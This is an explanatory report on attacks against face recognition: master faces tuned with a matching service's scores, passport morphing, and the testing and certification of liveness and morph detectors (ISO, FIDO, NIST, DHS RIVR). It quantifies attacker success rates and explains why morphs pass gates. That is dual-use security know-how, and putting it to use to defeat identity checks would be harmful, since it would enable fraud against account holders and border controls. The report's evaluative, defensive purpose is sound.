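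The method's largest advantage over random faces, a factor of 9.5, came from only five attempts and a handful of matches. On the same test, a set of ten master faces matched fewer people than the set of five (0.049% instead of 0.076%), which shows how unstable such small counts are. Results for 30 attempts are more reliable. The table gives the chance of at least one acceptance at an FMR of one in 100,000. CASIA-WebFace is another public collection, with 10,572 people.

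| Target | LFW, random faces | LFW, master faces | CASIA-WebFace, random faces | CASIA-WebFace, master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 0.050% | 0.211% | 0.062% | 0.285% |
| ArcFace | 0.039% | 0.157% | 0.040% | 0.309% |
| AdaFace | 0.040% | 0.065% | 0.064% | 0.202% |
| Amazon | 0.041% | 0.114% | 0.045% | 0.153% |

Master faces did better than random faces in every case, by a factor of 1.6 to 7.7. Paik and colleagues think the gain was smaller on Amazon than on the open models because they had to estimate cosines from Amazon's confidence scores. They also used a simpler version of the attack on Amazon to save money.

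To measure how much an account with the service helps, the researchers also made master faces using only their own model. In 30 attempts against Amazon, these faces succeeded 0.065% of the time on LFW and 0.057% on CASIA-WebFace, a little better than random faces but much worse than faces made with Amazon's scores. Against ElasticFace, however, they did almost as well as the tailored faces. The older master faces may therefore have failed on new models as much because of how they were made as because master faces generally don't transfer.

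### How much does a master-face attacker gain?

The gain is large in relative terms but small for an attacker targeting one victim. Thirty blind attempts at an FMR of one in 100,000 succeed about 0.03% of the time, and a 9.5-fold improvement would raise this to about 0.3%, close to the highest rate in the table. By contrast, an attacker with 100 scores against the victim's record succeeded more than 90% of the time against Amazon at its strictest recommended threshold.

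An attacker who will take any account has better prospects. At the highest rate in the table, thirty attempts on each of 10,000 accounts would open about 31 of them, compared with four using random faces. A limit on attempts per account does little to stop an attacker who can move on to the next account, so the operator also needs to limit attempts from the same device or source.

One-to-many systems give the attacker a similar advantage. Suppose a door opens for any of 1,000 enrolled people, and a set of 30 master faces has a 0.153% chance of matching each person, as on Amazon with CASIA-WebFace. If the matches are independent, the door opens about 78% of the time, compared with 36% for 30 random faces. An FMR of one in 100,000 is therefore too lenient for such a door even against random faces, and a stricter threshold would help against both random and master faces.

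Allowing fewer attempts also helps. On Amazon, reducing the limit from 30 attempts to five cut the attack's success rate from 0.114% to 0.046% on LFW, and from 0.153% to 0.014% on CASIA-WebFace. Withholding the target system's scores makes no difference, because the attacker gets scores from their own account with the matching service.

Only the company that runs the matching service can make those scores less useful to an attacker. Paik and colleagues suggest adding random noise to them, since small errors make it harder to choose good master faces, but did not test this. If the service added fresh noise to every reply, an attacker could repeat each comparison and average the results, and 100 repeats would reduce the noise tenfold. Adding the same noise each time someone compares the same two pictures would prevent this.

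## Can one reference photograph be made to match two people?

A morphing attack changes the stored record, unlike the attacks described so far, which change the picture that the system compares with it. Two people blend their faces into a single photograph, called a morph, and one of them uses it to apply for a passport. If the agency accepts the photograph, both can pass verification with the same genuine passport.

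*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduces the attack with a story about a criminal who wants to take a cheap flight. He can't use his own passport because the police are looking for him, so he calls a friend. In the University of Bologna's *Face Morphing*, their research group describes this work as the first to show that automatic face recognition is very sensitive to blended pictures.

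Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, explain how the friend can help. In several countries, applicants supply their own passport photograph. The friend, who has no criminal record, applies with the morph. If the morph looks enough like the friend, the officer accepts it and the agency issues a real passport, which passes every optical and electronic check on the document. The wanted man then uses the passport at an automatic gate, which compares his face with a photograph made partly from his own.

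### Why doesn't a perfect live picture prevent this?

Only the reference photograph is fake. Presentation attack detection (PAD) correctly finds a live face at the gate, and a check for injected video correctly finds none. A better camera does not solve the problem, because it gives the matcher a clearer image of a man whose features really are in the passport photograph.

It isn't even clear that the matcher makes a mistake, since the morph does resemble both people. The mistake is to assume that a reference shows only one person. Tests of the false match rate (FMR) rely on the same assumption. (In the Pepper's ghost attack by Fitzsimmons and Czajka, by contrast, the reference is genuine.)

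People have used morphs to cross borders. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* (2022) covers a talk by Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry. In 2020, several passengers on one flight got through automatic gates with morphed passports before a Polish border guard caught one. The holders wanted to claim refugee status in Canada and had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros each. Nobody knows how common this is. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, note that the known cases were discovered through traditional border and immigration work, which presumably misses others.

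### How can one template be close to two people's?

Suppose the two people's templates, a and b, are at right angles, as those of typical strangers are. The point halfway between them on the sphere is:

m = (a + b) ÷ √2

Suppose the face embeddings of two strangers, a and b, are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0. An ideal morph lies halfway between them, so its similarity to each is (1 + 0) ÷ √2, or 0.71. This puts it 45 degrees from each person, and a threshold of 0.40 accepts anything within 66 degrees. At that threshold, an ideal morph of almost any two strangers would match both.

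If the two templates have a similarity of c instead of zero, the halfway point's similarity to each is √((1 + c) ÷ 2). If two people look somewhat alike and c = 0.30, this similarity is 0.81. Choosing a similar-looking partner therefore helps to fool the matcher as well as the officer.

A real morph falls short of this ideal for two reasons. The attackers blend pictures, not templates, so the template of the finished morph won't lie exactly halfway. The gate also compares the morph with a new picture, not with the one that went into the blend. Suppose that the morph's template has a similarity of 0.85 to the ideal one, and that two genuine pictures of the same person typically have a similarity of 0.75. If these errors are unrelated, the similarities multiply:

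0.71 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.45

This is well below 0.71 but still above the threshold.

The operator could raise the threshold, but genuine travellers would pay for it. Suppose genuine scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and morph scores follow one with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.08:

| Threshold | Morph comparisons rejected | Genuine comparisons rejected |
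|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 0.60 | 97% | 11% |
| 0.71 | 99.9% | 37% |

Rejecting nearly all the morphs means also turning away about one in nine genuine travellers. These numbers are invented, and the real share turned away could be higher because faces change as passports age.

### How often do matchers accept morphs?

The usual measure is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR). A morph counts only if it matches new pictures of both contributors, so the lower of the two scores has to reach the threshold:

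MMPMR(T) = morphs whose lower score is at or above T ÷ all morphs

Like any attack success rate, it means little without the FMR at the same threshold. Ferrara and Franco tested three commercial matchers, all top performers in NIST's verification test, at the makers' thresholds for a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000. Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommends that rate for automatic gates. These are the averages for the three matchers:

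| Collection | Morphs | MMPMR |
|---|---|---|
| BIOLAB-1.0 | 80 | 95.0% |
| AMSL | 2,175 | 92.7% |
| MorphDB, digital | 100 | 62.7% |
| MorphDB, printed and scanned | 100 | 61.0% |
| SOTAMD, digital | 2,045 | 55.4% |
| SOTAMD, printed and scanned | 3,703 | 52.2% |

The first two collections contain only morphs that blend two faces equally. The others include morphs that favour one person, and SOTAMD also uses new pictures taken under gate-like conditions, with uneven lighting. Printing and scanning a morph, as happens to many passport photographs, barely reduced its chance of matching.

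The proportions of the blend mattered much more. On the digital SOTAMD pictures, the matchers accepted 80% of equal blends for both people but only 32% of blends that were 70% one person and 30% the other. The geometry predicts a drop of this kind, because a template mixed 70/30 has a similarity of 0.92 to the first person and only 0.39 to the second. The attackers also have to get the picture past the passport officer. Weighting the blend toward the applicant makes that more likely, but it can make the matcher less likely to accept the picture for both people.

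MMPMR is also an average over all the morphs in a collection. Ferrara and Franco point out that real criminals would discard the weak ones, which would raise their success rate.

NIST uses a stricter FMR of one in 10,000. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, highlight four matchers, shown here with their false non-match rates (FNMR) on ordinary photographs:

| Matcher | MMPMR | FNMR |
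|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 | 24% | under 1% |
| General-purpose matcher | 39% | 1.2% |
| tinkoff-001 | 11% | 2.4% |
| Matcher designed to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% |

Cybercore-002 accepted 24% of morphs for both people, 2,400 times the rate at which it accepted strangers. The matcher designed to resist morphs accepted them much less often, but it rejected one genuine pair in nine, about the same rate as in the invented example.

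These results are four years old, but in a 2026 talk, NIST's Mei Ngan said that the most accurate algorithms were still highly susceptible to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

### Do more accurate matchers accept more morphs?

Biometric Update's 2022 article summarized NIST's results as showing that more accurate algorithms tend to be particularly vulnerable. A plausible reason is that, in the calculation above, a morph's score rises in proportion to the score between two genuine pictures of the same person. If a better model raised the genuine score from 0.75 to 0.90, the morph's score would rise from 0.45 to 0.54.

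But part of the pattern is automatic, because a poor matcher that rejects many genuine pairs will tend to reject morphs too. In the extreme case, a matcher that rejected everybody would accept no morphs. The evidence is weaker among good matchers. In NIST's four examples, the matcher with the lowest FNMR accepted fewer morphs than the one with the next lowest, and four hand-picked examples can't establish a trend.

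Ngan's 2026 talk gives a better comparison because it follows the same developers over seven years. The miss rates of Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC fell markedly in that time, while their vulnerability to morphs fell little, if at all. This supports a narrower claim than the one from 2022. Making matchers more accurate on ordinary photographs has not enabled them to reject morphs, but it hasn't clearly made them more vulnerable either.

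According to Biometric Update, NIST hopes that morphing "may naturally go away" if developers find a way to tell twins apart. A matcher that could separate identical twins would have to rely on details that two very similar faces don't share, and a blend may not preserve those details for both people.

### Can software detect a morph?

NIST opened a test of morph detectors in June 2018 and published a full report, NIST IR 8292, in March 2020. The morphs range from crude ones made with tools anyone can use to high-quality ones made with commercial software. NIST counts the morphs each detector misses at a fixed rate of false alarms on genuine photographs.

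Single-image detectors check the suspect photograph alone for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or doubled edges around the eyes. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that nearly all of these detectors missed more than 88% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs in one collection, made with a technique the university had also developed. When NIST printed and scanned the same pictures, that detector missed more of the morphs, while most of the others flagged nearly every scanned photograph, genuine or not.

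Two-image detectors also use a picture known to be genuine, such as one from the gate. They usually build on face recognition, so they can compare identities instead of searching for the traces of a particular program. The difference shows in NIST's results on 323 high-quality morphs made by hand, again at a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Date | Missed by best single-image detector | Missed by best two-image detector |
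|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 100% | 100% |
| September 2021 | 98.5% | 100% |
| November 2022 | 95.4% | 35.7% |

The two-image detector in the last row, secunet_002, missed between 9% and 36% of morphs across NIST's collections. But when Ngan and colleagues allowed only one false alarm in 1,000, it missed every morph.

In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs, at a false alarm rate of 1%, if they had trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, they could catch well below 40%. The best two-image detectors caught between 72% and 90%, whatever software had made the morphs. As with PAD, an attacker would choose a method that the detector hasn't seen, so the lower figure for single-image detectors is more relevant.

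Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if morphs are rare. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 carries a morphed passport, and a gate uses a detector that catches 72% of morphs with a false alarm rate of 1%. Among a million travellers, it catches 72 of the 100 morphs and stops about 10,000 innocent people, so only one alarm in 140 is correct. The results table on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page now uses a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%, but at that rate the gate would still stop about 3,000 innocent people. This may be why Ngan suggested running detectors behind the scenes at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

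### What should an agency do about a suspected morph?

Ngan and Grother's guidelines, published as NIST IR 8584 in August 2025, recommend choosing the detector's threshold according to the risk and the staff available. A passport office might set it so that its reviewers can handle each day's false alarms. A service that enrols people remotely might accept more false alarms and send everyone it flags to a staffed office.

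For gates, they suggest loosening the face matcher slightly to make up for the detector's false alarms, although this would let more impostors through. This can't recover much if the matcher is already good. The best algorithms reject about 0.14% of genuine travellers when comparing visa photographs with border ones, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would cause nearly all the wrongful stops. They also suggest skipping morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves, which looks more useful.

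If a gate flags a passport, an officer can take a new, high-quality picture of the traveller and run three comparisons. The passport photograph should match the new picture better than it matched the gate's picture, and the two pictures taken that day should match each other best. If the passport photograph still scores unusually low against the new picture, poor image quality at the gate can't be the reason. Ageing might be the reason, but not if the passport is recent. In that case a morph becomes more likely, although injury or plastic surgery could also lower the score.

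The officer can also look for scars, moles or ear shapes that appear in only one picture. Some passports contain fingerprints or iris images, which a second traveller would also have to match. Agencies often collect these in person, so they are harder to manipulate.

A passport office can check for a morph by searching its own database with the application photograph. For a renewal, a genuine photograph should match the applicant's earlier ones very closely, while a morph should give lower match scores and may bring up two different people. Ngan and colleagues found in 2022 that this could work for renewals with few false alarms, but that it didn't work for new applications by people with no photographs on file.

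### How much does live enrolment help?

The most effective defence is to stop applicants from supplying their own photographs. Under attended live enrolment, a trusted official photographs the applicant in person, so the applicant cannot submit a morph. In their 2022 slides, Ngan and colleagues give Norway and Sweden as examples, with Germany to follow in 2025.

The main drawback is travel. Ngan and Grother suggest that vetted photographers in places such as town halls and post offices could take the pictures and send them straight to the agency. An unattended photo booth is less secure, because someone could hold a tablet showing a morph up to its camera. It needs presentation attack detection (PAD) and protection against tampering with the picture on its way to the agency.

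Live enrolment protects the passports a country issues after adopting it, but the country's gates also have to read passports issued elsewhere. Ferrara and Franco think it very unlikely that every country will switch. Passports issued before a switch also remain a risk. Where passports are valid for ten years, a morph accepted the day before the switch could keep working for a decade.

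## How is resistance to attack tested, and what does a pass establish?

Vendors of face verification software often show buyers a certificate that it resists attack. Attack tests and accuracy tests both produce a percentage, but the percentages mean different things.

To test resistance to attack, a laboratory decides which types of attack to try, makes examples of each, limits the time and skill its staff may use, and counts how many attempts succeed. Unlike the people in an accuracy test, the attacks can't be randomly sampled, because attackers choose what to do and keep finding new methods. Another laboratory that chose different attacks could get a very different result from the same product.

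The success rate of the most effective attack type matters most, because an informed attacker will use that type. Suppose a laboratory tries 14 types of attack 150 times each, and the product rejects every attempt with 13 of them but accepts half the attempts with the fourteenth. Overall, it accepts 75 of 2,100 attempts, or 3.6%, but an attacker who knows which type works succeeds 50% of the time.

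### Which standards cover attack tests?

ISO/IEC 30107-3, last revised in 2023, is the standard for testing presentation attack detection (PAD). It defines the error rates and what a test report should contain, but whoever runs a certification programme sets the pass mark. It defines the share of accepted attacks (IAPAR) separately for each type of artefact, so an average over all types doesn't meet the definition.

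ISO/IEC 19989 adds the methods of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. It rates an attack by its "attack potential", meaning how capable an attacker has to be to carry it out. The usual factors are time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product, access to it, and how hard it is to obtain a copy of the victim's face. FIDO Alliance simplifies these factors into three levels:

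| Level | Time | Skill | Examples for faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | under a day | layman | printed photograph, photograph on a phone |
| B | under a week | proficient | paper mask, video of the victim moving and blinking |
| C | over a week | expert | silicone or theatrical mask |

FIDO's laboratories test six types of attack from level A and eight from level B, but none from level C. A certified product may therefore never have been tested against a silicone mask, which the median algorithm in NIST's 2023 test missed more than 80% of the time.

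Both standards leave out most injection attacks. ISO/IEC 19989 leaves them to general IT security testing unless the injected image exploits a weakness in the recognition algorithm. The European specification CEN/TS 18099 does provide a method for testing injection attack detection. An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development.

Few vendors have results under the European specification so far. iProov (2025) reports that its product passed a test by Ingenium Biometrics at "Level 4 (High)" in September 2025. In October 2026, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) described the vendors with confirmed compliance as an exclusive group. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium said earlier that year that both the detection technology and its standardised tests were still maturing, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric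 injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*. Ingenium sells such tests, so he had little reason to understate their quality.

### What do certification programmes require?

FIDO runs one programme for selfie checks against identity documents and another for biometric sign-in on devices. These are the limits in version 4.1 of its requirements, from January 2025:

| Programme | Strangers accepted (FAR) | Genuine users rejected (FRR) | Attacks accepted (IAPAR) |
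|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie check, Level 1 | 1% | 7% | 7% of any type, 4% overall |
| Selfie check, Level 2 | 0.033% | 7% for a photographed document, 5% for an image read from its chip | 7% of any type, 4% overall |
| Device sign-in, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 1% or 0.01% | 7% or 5% | 15% of any type |
| Device sign-in, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 1% or 0.01% | 7% or 5% | 7% of any type |

Both programmes require a figure for attacks as well as the rate for strangers. At Level 2, a selfie check is allowed to accept attacks of one type about 200 times as often as strangers. The product in the example above would meet the 4% overall limit but fail because of the 7% limit on each type.

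The 0.033% limit reflects the size of the test more than how accurate matchers are. A Level 2 test has 100 people, who form 4,950 pairs. FIDO requires 80% confidence, so it replaces the rule of three with a "rule of 1.61" (the natural logarithm of five). If the matcher accepts none of the pairs, the upper limit on its FAR is 1.61 ÷ 4,950, or 0.033%. At Level 1, which uses only 25 people, the vendor must also supply its own test data showing a FAR of one in 10,000 or better.

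The attack limits used to be much looser. A draft from January 2018 let a product pass even if it accepted nearly half the attacks of the type it handled worst, as long as it accepted less than 20% of attacks for most other types. FIDO cut the limit to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% level for devices in 2021.

Version 5.0 will include more people in Level 2 tests and lower the limits for FAR and FRR, as Stephanie Schuckers explained at a FIDO conference in October 2026. Biometric Update reports that the changes aim to align more closely with NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines. The changes it describes concern error rates for strangers and genuine users, which are easier to measure than an attacker's chance of success.

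NIST's guidelines cover people who use US government services online. The third revision required an FMR of one in 1,000 and recommended that systems stop at least 90% of presentation attacks. In 2023, NIST proposed tightening the FMR to one in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. NIST published the final fourth revision, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Galluzzo and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025. It adds requirements for injection attack detection. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has written criteria for these requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The volume on checking new applicants also requires an independent evaluation of the biometrics.

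Google likewise added separate acceptance rates for attacks in Android 8.1.

FIDO's requirements are weakest on injection attacks, in which an attacker replaces the camera feed. Under version 4.1, the vendor documents its protections, and the laboratory checks the documents without attempting an attack. A product with acceptable documentation can therefore pass even if its camera feed is easy to replace. The FIDO Alliance suggests that later versions may add penetration testing.

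### How much does a clean result prove?

For each type of attack, a FIDO laboratory makes one artefact for each of 15 volunteers and presents it ten times, for 150 attempts in total. If none succeeds and the attempts are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3 ÷ 150, or 2%, on the attack's success rate.

That is 20,000 times an FMR of one in a million. Showing that an attack succeeds no more than once in a million attempts would take three million attempts without a success. At 30 seconds each, the longest FIDO recommends for an attempt, testing one type of attack would take almost three years without a break.

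The real limit is higher than 2% because the attempts are not independent. If PAD detects a printed photograph once, it will probably detect the same print again. In the extreme case, where all ten attempts with each artefact have the same outcome, the test has only 15 independent results, and the upper limit rises to 18%.

A product can also pass when some attacks succeed. FIDO allows ten successes in 150 attempts, or 6.7%, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 11% even if the attempts are independent. When FIDO tests how often a product accepts strangers or rejects genuine users, it compares the top of a confidence interval with its limit, but for attacks it uses the raw count. It argues that vendors will aim well below the limit to avoid failing by bad luck, which is probably true of most of them.

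An attacker's chance of getting in also depends on the number of attempts. FIDO allows a selfie check to give each user up to five transactions, but it recommends turning the limit off during the test and reports the attack success rate per transaction. If an attack succeeds 6.7% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who uses all five has a 29% chance of getting in. The chance is lower if an artefact that fails once tends to keep failing.

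The certificate that FIDO Alliance (2024) issued for iProov's Dynamic Liveness shows how easy it is to misread such results. It lists an FRR of 0.14%, a FAR of 0.021% for strangers who made no effort to deceive the system, and an IAPAR of 0.00% for attackers. The test for strangers can draw on every pairing of the volunteers, while the attack figure covers only the artefacts the laboratory made. If the laboratory ran the required 150 attempts per type of artefact, the upper limit for each type is still at least 2%, about 95 times the FAR. The certificate therefore doesn't establish that attackers are less likely to be accepted than strangers.

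These limits apply only to attacks the laboratory tried, and NIST's 2023 test showed that software can reliably stop one type of attack and often miss another.

### What did the Homeland Security tests find?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests the separate parts of a remote identity check at the Maryland Test Facility. In an earlier series, most selfie matchers had difficulty with thresholds set to meet a target false match rate, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. Many also had trouble extracting a template from the photo on an identity document, particularly when the face was rotated.

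The next series, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, tested 16 selfie matchers, seven document checkers and 18 PAD systems. The matching test involved 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* gives the results that DHS presented in September 2026:

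| Part of the check | Genuine users accepted (median) | Fraud stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie matching | 99% | 99.99% of impostors, in over 7.8 million attempts |
| PAD | 96% | 53% of the most successful type of attack (median) |
| Document check | 79% | 87% of fraudulent documents (median) |

The three acceptance rates multiply to 75%, which agrees with DHS's finding that about one legitimate user in four failed to complete the whole process.

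The last column shows how little a buyer can learn about attacks from the matching result. The matchers accepted one stranger in 10,000, while the median PAD system missed 47% of attempts using the most successful attack. Someone who has the victim's genuine document and a good copy of their face mainly has to get past PAD. Someone with a forged document bearing their own photograph can present their own live face, so neither PAD nor the matcher would stop them. The median document checker would miss 13% of such forgeries.

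The best PAD systems did much better than the median. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports these results, in which "active" systems ask the user to do something and "passive" ones don't:

| System | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
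| Unnamed active system | 0% | about 6% |

Only four of the 18 systems met DHS's threshold for missed attacks: three of the six active systems and one of the 12 passive ones.

A high rejection rate doesn't guarantee security. One document checker rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones.

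Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) found that commercial PAD systems did significantly worse in low light, or when the software took the picture automatically. A product certified in a well-lit laboratory may therefore work less well when someone applies from a dark bedroom.

### How is DHS extending its tests to deepfakes?

In September 2026, DHS announced that the next round of its RIVR tests would include deepfakes and AI-generated documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Vendors of document checkers can choose to have their systems tested on digitally created or altered documents. A separate experimental track will test deepfake detectors on images from several generation methods, to find out whether a detector that catches images made by one method also catches those made by others.

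DHS is asking each detector's vendor to contribute 1,000 deepfakes that its own product catches but that others may miss. This is a good way to find weaknesses, because every company has a reason to look for deepfakes that its competitors miss. However, the rule excludes deepfakes that fool every participant's detector, though DHS is also seeking attack data from other organisations.

A test on a collection of deepfakes measures whether a detector recognises them, not whether an attacker could insert one into the camera's data, which depends on the phone, the app and the connection to the server. A vendor could do well in this track and still need a separate injection test.

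In the document track, DHS will treat a system error as a rejection, so an error on a fraudulent document counts as a success for the product and an error on a genuine one counts against it. This is sensible if the real service also refuses people when its software fails. If staff let them through instead, the test will overestimate security.

Selfie matchers and document checkers are due for testing by 20 November 2026, while the PAD and deepfake tests will run into 2027. DHS will hide vendors' names by default, as it did in 2025, though vendors may identify themselves. DHS expects to publish names by default from the following round. Until then, a buyer has to ask each vendor whether it took part and which results are its own.

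### Why is an attacker who adapts a harder test?

Most tests use attacks fixed in advance. FIDO requires the laboratory to give the vendor its recipes and materials well before testing, so the vendor can adapt its product to those attacks. A reasonable argument for this is that published recipes make results from different laboratories comparable, and that a vendor that fixes a known weakness has improved its product.

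An attacker can study the product first and then change the attack. Suppose a product always stops 49 of the 50 variants of an attack, but the other variant succeeds half the time. A laboratory that picks one variant at random and tries it 150 times has a 98% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who spends the same 150 attempts trying every variant three times has an 87.5% chance of finding the one that works, and can then keep using it.

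An attacker needs a device to practise on, and FIDO assumes that sign-in devices are easy to get because anyone can buy one. A limit of five attempts on the victim's account does not stop the attacker from practising on their own phone.

FIDO's test adapts to the product to some extent. Four of the eight level B attacks have to suit the product's technology, and the laboratory needs access to the product to choose them. But the laboratory chooses them before the scored attempts begin. In a fully adaptive test, the staff would change an attack after each failure and keep whatever changes brought it closer to success.

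Adaptive tests cost more, and their outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill, so two products may get different results because different people attacked them. They are also poor at estimating rates, since the attempts influence one another. They are still useful because a single repeatable success proves that a weakness exists, and 150 failures with a fixed recipe can't rule one out.

### What is a certificate worth?

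A certificate is good evidence that a product stops simple attacks. The median algorithm in NIST's test missed 40% of prints and screens, and a product that accepted that many would fail FIDO's test. Attacking a certified product will probably take more time, skill or money. For fraudsters who attack thousands of accounts, an extra day's work on each can make the crime unprofitable.

To get a certificate, a vendor has to let someone else test its product. The laboratory has to check that its copies of the victims' faces resemble them, for example by showing that a system without presentation attack detection (PAD) matches the copies to the victims.

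A certificate can remain valid for years while attacks improve. iProov's certificate, for example, is based on a test in June 2024 and expires in January 2028. Buyers may also see only the summary, because the laboratory is allowed to give its report only to the vendor and FIDO, and the vendor decides who else can read it.

Paravision, which had the best passive result in the 2025 Rally, argues in *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* that certificates from the testing laboratory iBeta are a useful baseline and the DHS test is a better buying guide. The company benefits from that view, but buyers do learn more from a head-to-head test than from a pass mark, because two certified products can differ greatly.

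In a targeted test in 2026, the ethical hacking firm Citadelo spent 16 days trying to inject video into Innovatrics' identity verification software, without access to the source code or internal documents. The test was part of a customer engagement that required independent proof. According to the companies, every attempt failed, including attempts to replace the camera feed and to alter the app while it was running. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* reports both this test and a separate certificate from CLR Labs, which tested Innovatrics' PAD under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and 19989-3.

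This is better evidence about injection than a check of the vendor's paperwork, because skilled people tried to break the product and could change their approach as they learned. But it comes from only one team. If half of all such teams could break the system in 16 days, this one would still have an even chance of failing. The result is also weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who has several months, a former employee's knowledge of the code, or a method that nobody on the team knew.

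### What should a test report state?

At a minimum, a buyer needs:

- the FMR and FNMR at the threshold used for the attacks, with the effect of PAD on genuine users
- who took part in the accuracy test, how many people there were, and the FMR for the worst-affected group
- every type of attack the laboratory tried, with the time, skill and equipment it allowed
- what the attackers knew about the product, whether they could see scores, and whether they could practise and adapt
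- how many attempts the system allows before it locks, and whether the success rate is per attempt or per attacker
- the number of attempts and successes for each type, with an upper limit for the true rate

For injection attacks, the report should also list the points between the camera and the server that the testers attacked. The report should include the product's version and the test date, since an update can improve or worsen the result.

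An invented PAD result might read: "At an FMR of one in 100,000 and an FNMR of 0.5%, PAD rejected another 2% of genuine users. Testers who saw only the accept or reject decision made 150 attempts with printed photographs, none of which succeeded (upper limit 2%), and 150 with paper masks, six of which succeeded (4%, upper limit 8%). They did not test silicone masks or injection attacks." A buyer can learn more from this than from "0% attack success" or "99.99% accurate".
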